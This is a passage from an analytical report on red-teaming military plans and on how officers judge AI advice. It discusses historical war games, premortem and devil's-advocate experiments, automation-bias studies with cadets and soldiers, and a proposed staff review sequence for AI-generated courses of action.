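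General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, gave the command's side at a press briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said the real ships taking part had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. The simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet was suddenly within sight of the shore instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

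Van Riper's report deals with a related fault in the models, which had prevented one type of Blue missile from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the fleet's losses fell by only one ship. That answers the objection about air-launched missiles well, but it doesn't address the fleet's position or the missiles fired from land and sea. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site that sides firmly against Van Riper, acknowledges that the 752-page official report doesn't attribute the loss of the fleet to the simulation. It remains unclear how many ships would have survived in open water with working defences.

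Refloating the fleet was reasonable. Kernan had 17 days to complete the experiment and only 36 hours with the transport aircraft, and thousands of troops would have had nothing to do if the war had ended in its first week. Van Riper has a stronger complaint about what followed. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and instructed Red's chief of staff directly. Controllers told Red which air-defence radars to switch on so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue's sensors failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted his location every day from 5 August until a Blue raid killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

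Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance and said that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. But Kernan also acknowledged forcing a raid before conditions were right, because the aim was to see how fast commanders could plan it, not whether they would win. A scripted raid can legitimately measure how quickly a headquarters plans, but it can't show that the plan would beat an opponent. U.S. Joint Forces Command's later *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* blurs this difference by calling the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

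Red had exposed a serious flaw in Blue's assumption that Blue would choose when the fighting started. There is less evidence that the finding changed anything. Kernan put forward two of the four main concepts but held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, citing missing tools and unfinished methods, not the attack on the fleet. Joint Forces Command abandoned both in 2008 under a later commander, General James Mattis, who by then had two real wars to learn from.

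### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, a secret American war game played in June 1983, has the opposite reputation. Jones (2026) reconstructs it in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published in the US Army War College's War Room. He relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it.

Several hundred people played for twelve days, around the clock. The American side followed NATO's actual strategy and a modified version of the real US nuclear war plan. The Soviet side used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. After Soviet forces broke through in Germany, the Americans fired a few low-yield nuclear shells, expecting the Soviets to stop and accept a ceasefire. The Soviets responded with similar nuclear strikes. Both sides escalated step by step, explaining their actions over a hotline that neither side trusted, until the game ended in general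 nuclear war and half a billion deaths.

The game clearly exposed the flawed assumption that a limited nuclear strike would end the fighting. According to Bracken, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, immediately rejected several ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons. If Bracken is right, this is the best case on record of a war game leading to a change in strategy.

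The evidence for that change is thin. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions that remove its findings. NATO's formal strategy, the 1967 document that the American side had followed, stayed in force until 1991. Weinberger may have changed the secret American plans without changing NATO's strategy, but outsiders have only the participants' accounts of that.

Americans also played the Soviets, so the game revealed a conflict between two American beliefs, one about what a limited strike would achieve and the other about how Soviet commanders would respond. The game couldn't show which belief was right, but finding the conflict was still valuable, because a plan that fails against its own side's view of the enemy needs revision.

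### Why these records give no catch rate

This evidence doesn't show how often red teams catch bad plans. Calculating that rate requires a count of all the flawed plans they reviewed, including the forgotten ones. Suppose red teams reviewed 100 flawed plans and caught 80. Staffs would fix those, and historians would have no disaster to write about. Most of the other 20 would never be used or would fail for unrelated reasons, but one might lose a battle and become famous. Even if the red teams had caught only five, that battle might still be the only case historians recorded.

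Retellings of Midway or Millennium Challenge also tend to make the warning clearer and the people who ignored it more foolish. For example, Just Security writes that Van Riper's critique received no response, but Kernan told reporters a month after the date on the critique that he had read it, and he publicly rejected its main charge. Controlled experiments are less vivid, but they include the cases where little happened.

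### Experiments on the premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem on the theory that people criticise a plan more easily if they first imagine that it has failed, because criticism then looks less disloyal.

Collins's *The premortem* summarises an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) in which 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

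Lower confidence in a plan helps only if the plan is weaker than people thought. A method that made people doubt every plan equally would have scored well in this experiment, but it wouldn't help them tell sound plans from bad ones. The rise in confidence afterwards could also be a bad sign, since people may feel reassured by a fix that doesn't work.

A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington looked at the number and kind of reasons people gave for events. It is the source of advocates' frequent claim that imagining an event as already past improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%, but people who give more reasons aren't necessarily more accurate.

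The test closest to military planning measured performance as well as opinions. Fifty-two US Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem in half of them and a standard military method of checking plans in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. These results are encouraging, but the exercises were short obstacle problems with no opponent. The premortem's advantage over similar methods is less certain. When 72 people assessed a plan individually, a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case. In a later test with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, it did produce more reasons.

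### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Most of the experiments gave students business problems, but the finding is relevant to a staff that has just received a confidently worded proposal from an AI.

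Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that, in their experiments, groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate, even when the advocate made similar arguments. People who faced an advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. A likely explanation is that people don't have to take an objection seriously when the speaker may not believe it.

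The two findings are compatible because an assigned critic is better than none, and a sincere one is better still. For the night run, the staff should first look for an officer who prefers the two naval ships and ask that officer to make the case for them. If everyone prefers the ferries, appointing a critic is still worthwhile, but the commander shouldn't take the critic's failure to persuade anyone as evidence that the plan is sound.

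### Competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method from intelligence work. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the port, the columns could be "the enemy is watching the main approach" and "the enemy is watching the coastal channel". A drone over the open sea fits both, so it doesn't help the staff choose between them, but a radar that has just moved to the channel counts against the first.

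In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested whether the method reduces confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's view. Half of the 50 intelligence analysts in the study were trained in the method and used it on a problem with a known correct probability, though they skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

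In a related paper a year earlier, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that a simple correction worked much better. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the probabilities across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%.

A staff can do the same for p, the probability that the enemy is watching the main approach, where the ferries needed more than 65%. Suppose three officers judge the two possibilities separately:

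| Officer | Main approach | Coastal channel | Main approach after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Third | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The first officer's two figures add up to 120%, so the staff subtracts 10 points from each. The third officer's add up to 130%, so it subtracts 15 points from each. This lowers the average for the main approach from 70%, which favours the ferries, to about 62%, which favours the ships. The correction takes a minute and doesn't require any officer to change their mind about the evidence.

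### A premortem on the night run

The premortem has become a standard tool in military red teaming. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* follows Klein's sequence. People who know the plan hear that it has failed, spend a few minutes writing down reasons on their own, and then read them out in turn. The group revises the plan to address the worst problems and returns to the list as the operation goes on. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021) also teaches the technique. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, adapt it for national security plans that have been drafted but not yet launched. Participants in their version also judge which failures are at all likely.

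Writing alone comes first because the first person to speak would otherwise set the subject for everyone else. For the port, the facilitator might say: "It is hour 72. The port has received 80 tonnes, and the commander wants to know why." The facilitator shouldn't hint at a cause. The answers could include these:

| Reason for the failure | Is it likely? | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A ferry broke down in the shallow channel and blocked those behind it | Yes, with old ferries in single file | Send a tug, and put the least reliable ferries last |
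| The port's own guns fired on twelve unknown ships in the dark | Yes, unless someone warns the gunners | Agree recognition signals before sailing |
| The quay filled up because the port had no trucks to clear it | Possible, and nobody has asked | Load the cargo on trailers that can drive off |
| The medicine was on the last ferry to unload | Yes, because nobody set a loading order | Divide the medicine among the first four ferries |
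| A storm scattered the ferries | Unlikely on the current forecast | Check the forecast again before sailing |

The first row corrects the review of assumptions, which treated a breakdown as tolerable because the port needs only ten of the twelve ferries. The staff had considered how many ferries could fail, but not where. A breakdown is tolerable at the quay or in the open sea, but in a narrow channel, a breakdown on the third ferry could stop the nine behind it, and only two ferries would deliver their cargo, a total of 80 tonnes. The medicine is a separate problem, because the operation could deliver all 480 tonnes on time and still bring the most urgent supplies last.

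All five failures are invented, so they illustrate what a useful answer looks like but aren't evidence that a premortem would find them. "Poor coordination" would not be a useful answer, because it fits any plan and is too vague to fix by Thursday.

### AI plans and AI red teams

There appears to be no published trial through 2026 in which a red team challenged AI-generated military plans and someone counted the flaws it caught, or in which an AI red team did the same to plans by human staffs. Judges in the Air Force's DASH experiments graded the machines' options, but the published accounts don't describe anyone challenging those options and sending them back to be fixed.

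The nearest evidence comes from outside the military. In a 2024 randomised experiment by Chiang and colleagues, small groups made predictions with advice from an AI system while a language model played devil's advocate. The researchers found some evidence that groups became better at judging when to follow the advice if the language model argued against the AI's recommendation, though the task was much simpler than judging a military plan.

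In the meantime, a staff has to reason from evidence about human planners, and a machine's option may be easier to criticise in some ways and harder in others. Criticising it may embarrass no one, because nobody in the room wrote it, at least until the commander says it looks good. But a red team can ask a human planner what the 4-hour unloading time was based on and expect an honest answer, whereas a language model may make up a plausible source. A model that plays the red team might also leave out the same things as the model that wrote the plan, since different models tend to give similar answers. It is safer to let people write their lists first and then add the model's.

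The number of options is also a practical problem. If a premortem takes half an hour, ten options would take five hours. Staffs should save it for the one or two options that have passed the calculations and are about to go to the commander.

### What separates useful challenge from theatre

In the three historical games, challengers seem to have had more effect when they were independent of the plan's owners, when they reported before the owners had committed to the plan, and when someone had to respond to their findings. Three famous games can't prove that these conditions matter, and nobody has varied all of them in an experiment with military staffs. But the conditions help explain why findings of similar quality had such different effects.

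Independence depends on who can overrule the challenger. Van Riper was fairly independent at first. Filters on his team's workstations removed information about Blue's true positions, and he hid his plans even from the person playing Red's head of state. But the command that had developed the concepts also employed the controllers, and its exercise director could replace his decisions. Ugaki was less independent because he was judging his own headquarters' plan. In Proud Prophet, the umpires worked under Thomas Schelling, an economist who had no war plan to defend. At the port, the officer who chose the ferries shouldn't decide whether a simulated missile hits one.

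The Japanese staff found the gap in its searches only two days before the fleet sailed. Proud Prophet tested plans for a war that nobody had started, so Weinberger could easily change his mind. A 72-hour deadline leaves much less time for changes. Staff working to that deadline should run their premortem before the ferries start loading, when they can move the medicine by changing a list instead of unloading a ship. A half-hour premortem at that point fits within even a 7.6-hour margin.

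In Proud Prophet, Weinberger and Vessey made the main American decisions themselves, through stand-ins who concealed their involvement, so they saw for themselves that their strategy had failed. Van Riper, by contrast, had to write a report, which stayed secret for more than two decades. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a researcher requested it in 2013 and received a partly censored copy eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

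A staff can require an answer to each finding by adding a column to its table. Beside each finding, a named officer writes that the plan has changed, explains why the finding is wrong, or records that the commander accepts the risk. Ugaki could honestly have written there that high-level bombers rarely hit a moving ship, and the next officer to read it might then have asked about dive-bombers.

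## How human reviewers treat machine advice

Tracing assumptions, adding up hours and playing the enemy depend on officers overruling a machine when it is wrong and listening to it when it is right. Several recent experiments have tested whether soldiers, cadets and civilians do this. The results are less alarming than many writers on military AI expected, but hardly any of the experiments asked people to judge a plan.

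### Three different errors

Automation bias covers errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the officer follows wrong advice. For example, if the machine planner lists 4 hours to unload a ferry that really takes 6, and the officer copies the 4 into the timetable, the last of the 400 tonnes comes ashore too late. In an error of omission, the officer overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The night run assigns no crews, so an officer who relies on it may not look for any, even if all its information about the ferries is correct.

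Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct advice from a machine. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct warning that one berth is out of action, perhaps because the same tool's weather forecast was wrong last week.

Military crews have killed people both by accepting wrong machine advice and by rejecting correct advice. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames a mistake by an automated decision aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

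Researchers need to measure the errors separately because reducing one can increase another. An officer warned that the machine makes mistakes may follow less bad advice but also reject more good advice. The warning doesn't help the officer notice what the machine left out.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

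In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received a suggestion and could then change the answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI suggestion about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but don't yet know its limits. Participants who got every practice round of the task wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

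These percentages count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. A fall from 25% to 16% is an improvement only if people stopped following bad suggestions and kept following good ones. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence of this from participants who had done badly during practice. The share of their changes that were corrections was higher among those with more background in AI, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

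The high end of the curve is less certain, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The survey also compared different people instead of training anyone, so it doesn't show that a short course on AI would make an officer more gullible.

### West Point cadets and civilians

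In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results come only from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
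| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The table gives two rates for the cadets, 3.9% and 8.3%, mainly because the researchers divided by different totals. The lower rate is 20 errors in 516 rounds, which appear to include every easy round in which a cadet received AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so cadets could have followed wrong advice in only roughly 258. Dividing by 258 gives 7.8%, and the same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0%. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI barely changes these figures. For a staff estimating how often a cadet would follow a wrong suggestion, 8.3% is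 therefore the better figure.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for aversion. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean they rejected correct advice 89% of the time. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

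We can only guess at the real rate of aversion. During practice, the cadets got 77% of the aircraft right. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, about 60 of the 258 first answers needed correcting, and the cadets accepted a correction in about 29. That would mean they refused about half of the corrections they needed. A slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change this estimate a lot, so the study supports its finding about commission errors much better than its finding about aversion.

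Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got 52% right during practice, but they were still more careful after adjusting for this.

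The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given what they had been told. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who trusts a planner because of its testing should find out whether the tests included problems like the current one.

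The experiment couldn't measure omissions, where a person misses something because the machine gave no suggestion. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion, so in rounds without one their first answer was final.

### Approving a strike

The largest experiments on military personnel found that they were reluctant to rely on AI. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

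*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the two sources. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the weaker claim that explanations reduced aversion.

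This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But a difference in approval rates shows only that people treat two sources differently, not which group made better decisions. Someone who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may well be right. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Experiments on individuals could also miss over-reliance that comes from orders. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to review targets from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. They point out that an armed force can order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who obeys such an order may have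 no personal bias towards machines.

A disputed case from 2026 shows how hard it is to establish what happened in a real operation. A strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Anthropic's Claude with the Maven system to find and prioritise targets in Iran, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). It has not been established whether the AI proposed the school as a target or whether anyone accepted its advice without checking.

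### Labels that made no difference

Two Australian experiments in 2024 found neither over-reliance on AI nor any benefit from it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

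Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suspected that the first clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred the video for the second experiment. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

In some clips the stranger carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, and many trainees shot him. When the video was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if he carried the rifle and 32% if he carried the camera. Correcting the label did not significantly improve the odds.

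Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues offer some reasons in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiments. The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. The clips also left plenty of time to look. Most trainees felt sure of their decisions, even when they were wrong.

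With only 81 participants, the experiments could have missed a real effect. For one set of blurred clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. A difference that large would matter, but chance could explain it. Wrong labels helping people would also be odd, so the safest conclusion is that this design couldn't measure small effects.

The trainees' accounts didn't match their decisions. In 45% of responses about wrong labels in the blurred clips, trainees said the label had affected their decision negatively, yet there was no significant effect on accuracy. Staff officers who are asked whether the machine influenced them are likely to give similarly unreliable answers.

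### What senior officers say they trust

Surveys of trust have the same weakness, because they record what people say rather than what they do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, from whom the United States will choose its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including its precision, its independence from human control, and the number of civilians it killed.

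On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust, but whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

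In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko explains that the survey had nearly one hundred usable responses and that the officers were not a representative sample. The nearly 500 trainee officers in the November 2023 survey experiment were more trusting than those officers and more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

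The officers in Lushenko's survey never received advice or made a decision, though Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making. The survey also gave them the number of people the technology killed and saved, whereas an officer who reviews the night run must estimate the losses. Stated attitudes also may not predict behaviour. In the West Point study, people's general views of AI did not significantly predict who followed its wrong advice.

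### Why a plan is harder to judge

A COA is harder to check than an aircraft identification. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and someone with a guide to wing shapes can check which in ten seconds. A COA contains dozens of claims, and a reviewer may need to accept some and reject others, with no reference answer for the whole plan. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because a sound plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck, so officers learn less from experience than they would from identifying aircraft.

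Participants in the aircraft experiments also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A reviewer who opens a finished COA has no earlier answer to defend, so may be easier to persuade. This is one argument for having reviewers judge a problem before they see the advice.

Approving a strike is closer to reviewing a COA, because the officer evaluates somebody else's proposal. But refusing a strike is often the cautious choice, so some of the reluctance in the Israeli experiments could be reluctance to kill people on a machine's recommendation. The staff at the port has no such cautious choice, because the port gets nothing if the staff rejects both the ferries and the naval ships.

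The rate of bad advice in the aircraft tests was also unusual. About half of the suggestions were wrong, and a headquarters would be unlikely to keep a planner that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A staff that has used a planner successfully for six months may therefore check it less carefully than a cadet who uses it for twelve minutes. The Air Force's DASH experiments used much better tools, but the published results describe the quality of the options, not how often operators caught a bad one.

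### Experiments in which people judged plans

Two civilian studies from 2025 come closer to a staff's task. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

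When a plan was poor but looked plausible, people misjudged how far to trust the assistant. Letting them take part in the planning did not reliably solve this, because some of them made good plans worse.

An officer could easily do the same to the night run while appearing to review it carefully. Suppose the officer worries about missiles and delays the departure by eight hours so that the ferries approach the port in darkness. The original timetable had only 7.6 hours to spare, so the cargo would now miss the deadline by 24 minutes. If the rest of the timetable was right, the machine's plan would have worked without the officer's change.

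The number of changes reviewers make is therefore a poor sign of how well they review. This applies to both the entries that officers altered in the Fort Leavenworth trial and those they left alone.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, compared a language model with a conventional planning program. Participants judged plans for a problem written in a formal planning language, which defines every permitted action and its effects. Each plan was therefore either valid or invalid, so the researchers could check whether participants had judged it correctly.

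The correctness of the plans mattered most, both for trust and for how well people judged the plans. Explanations from the language model helped people judge more accurately but had little effect on how much they trusted it. The results suggested that having the model refine its plans could increase trust without any significant improvement in people's judgement.

The finding about refinement should concern a staff that works with a chatbot. If an officer points out that the night run has no recognition signals, the chatbot will add some within seconds. The exchange can feel like a thorough review even if the officer found only one of six flaws. Chen and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, so a larger one could give a different result.

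Neither study involved military staffs or an opponent. Someone who books the wrong flight also finds out fairly soon, while the staff may not learn that the berth figure was wrong until ferries are queuing outside the harbour. The studies still show, as the aircraft tests couldn't, that people can harm a good plan as well as accept a bad one.

### Explanations help when people can check them

Explanations helped in both the Israeli experiments and the study by Chen and colleagues. In a smaller controlled study, the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI agent's recommendations were more explainable. However, people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. In a headquarters, the officers best able to check an explanation may likewise be the least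 interested in reading it.

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations of AI output that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that work best make people engage with an output and verify it independently.

The Israeli result is also ambiguous, because explanations made people more willing to approve strikes on the AI's advice, which is an improvement if the advice was right and dangerous if it was wrong. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", but greater acceptance alone wouldn't prove this. The planning study offers better evidence on this point because it measured whether people judged correctly.

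For a COA, the content of the explanation probably matters more than its length. An officer can check "Two berths, from a harbour survey made before the port was cut off", and the survey's date gives a reason to doubt it. "The port's robust capacity supports rapid unloading" may sound reassuring, but it contains nothing to verify. Language models can also write convincing explanations for wrong conclusions, as they did when they judged research ideas for novelty. Reviewers should therefore test the claims in an explanation and not treat the explanation's quality as evidence that the option is sound.

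### Over-reliance or aversion?

Many legal and ethical writers assume that officers will approve almost anything a machine recommends. Shereshevsky objects that these writers rarely offer evidence and ignore research on aversion to machine advice. The military experiments support this objection. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice that they could check, Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence, and Australian trainees seem to have ignored their labels.

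But the experiments don't show that aversion is the bigger danger for a planning staff. The West Point figure of 44% seems to include people who were already right, and the Israeli study compared approval rates without showing which decisions were correct. In the aircraft and video experiments, people could look at the evidence and tended to trust what they saw, but a reviewer can't tell from looking at a COA whether the enemy will be watching the coastal channel.

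The most useful clue is that people who had done well in practice changed their answers less often than people who had done badly. If officers behave the same way, each will challenge the part of a plan they know best and accept the rest. A logistics officer would argue about unloading times but accept the missile's range, while an intelligence officer would do the opposite. No experiment has tested this with courses of action. If so, the same staff could show both aversion and over-reliance on a single page, and an average across the whole review would hide both.

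The volume of options could also change how people behave. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty in a day. A staff that receives options at a similar pace will have less time for each one. The aircraft and video tests can't show whether its members would still be sceptical after the first hundred options, because each person in those tests made only ten or twelve judgements.

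The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a planner produces ten options, seven of them sound. An officer who wrongly rejects three of the sound ones still has four left, but an officer who accepts one flawed option may send twelve ferries to a port that can't unload them. A staff with several options can therefore tolerate some unfair suspicion of them, but not of warnings, because a correct warning about a closed berth may come only once, and ignoring it could do as much harm as following bad advice.

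None of these military experiments tested how reviewers handle omissions. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because omissions were by far the most common failure when language models attempted mission analysis. Neither trust nor suspicion helps much with them. An officer could doubt every sentence of the night run, check each one against its source, and still not notice that nobody has asked the crews to sail.

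## Building a review and measuring what it catches

A staff can test whether its officers would notice that a plan relies on crews nobody has asked to sail. Someone deletes an equally important item from another plan, gives that plan to the officers to review, and sees who asks about the missing item. The result means little if one officer checks the arithmetic and the next reads only the summary, so the staff first needs a review that runs the same way each time.

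### The sequence

Quick checks that can reject an option come early, so that nobody spends an hour wargaming a plan when a simple calculation would show that its ferries arrive too late. The times below are suggestions for reviewing two or three options, and a staff should adjust them after its first few reviews.

| Step | Owner | Minutes | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write an estimate and a list of essentials | Each reviewer, alone | 20 | Everyone has handed in a page |
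| 2. Label facts, assumptions and inferences | Lead author of the mission analysis | 30 | Every figure has a source or a label; send the option back if an assumption removes the main problem |
| 3. Apply the screening tests | Logistics officer | 30 | Reject the option if it fails even with the most favourable inputs |
| 4. Change the request and rerun the planner | An officer who did not write the request | 30 | The planned runs are complete |
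| 5. Search for precedents | Historian or archivist | 30 | The search has covered the agreed records; skip this step if nothing depends on novelty |
| 6. Rescore any option from a simulation in a second model | An analyst from outside the simulation team | 30 | Send the option back if its advantage disappears |
| 7. Wargame | Red team leader, playing the enemy | 60 | The enemy has played its best reply to each option |
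| 8. Premortem | A facilitator from outside the planning team | 30 | A named officer has answered each likely cause of failure |
| 9. Compare the remaining options | Chief of staff | 20 | The commander has the figures and any unresolved objections |

Different people can do steps 4, 5 and 6 at the same time, which brings the total to 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the 72 hours have already started, the review uses nearly half of the ferries' 7.6-hour margin. The chief of staff should therefore have the ferries and crews assemble during the review.

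The stopping rules matter most when time is short. Without them, officers tend to keep working on whatever interests them, which leaves too little time for the later steps. If they start the wargame 20 minutes before the decision, they will probably rehearse the plan rather than test it.

### Judging first

In step 1, each reviewer reads the directive but not the option, then writes down a likely method, the tonnage it could deliver, the hour it would finish and the greatest danger. If the logistics officer writes that a ferry takes six hours to unload and the option lists four, the officer has a reason to ask where that figure came from.

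Nobody appears to have tested this remedy on staffs that review courses of action, but some experiments with aircrews are relevant. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA trials in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the electronic-checklist crews followed them more often and talked less with one another before deciding. Written estimates give officers something to discuss besides the machine's answer.

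*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) uses "aggregation" to mean that people and an AI tool judge separately before someone combines their judgements. The tool gets a vote, often a weighted one. Separate judgement is a good idea, but voting is a poor way to find flaws. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 60% of flawed options and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. A majority vote catches only 65% of the flawed options, because a reviewer who is alone in spotting a flaw, such as a closed berth, is outvoted. If a single objection is enough to reject an option, the three catch 94%, but they also reject 27% of the sound options instead of 3%. A staff can avoid most of these wrong rejections by letting one objection trigger a check of the disputed point. For example, if a reviewer objects that a berth is closed but the port confirms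 that both berths work, the option goes forward.

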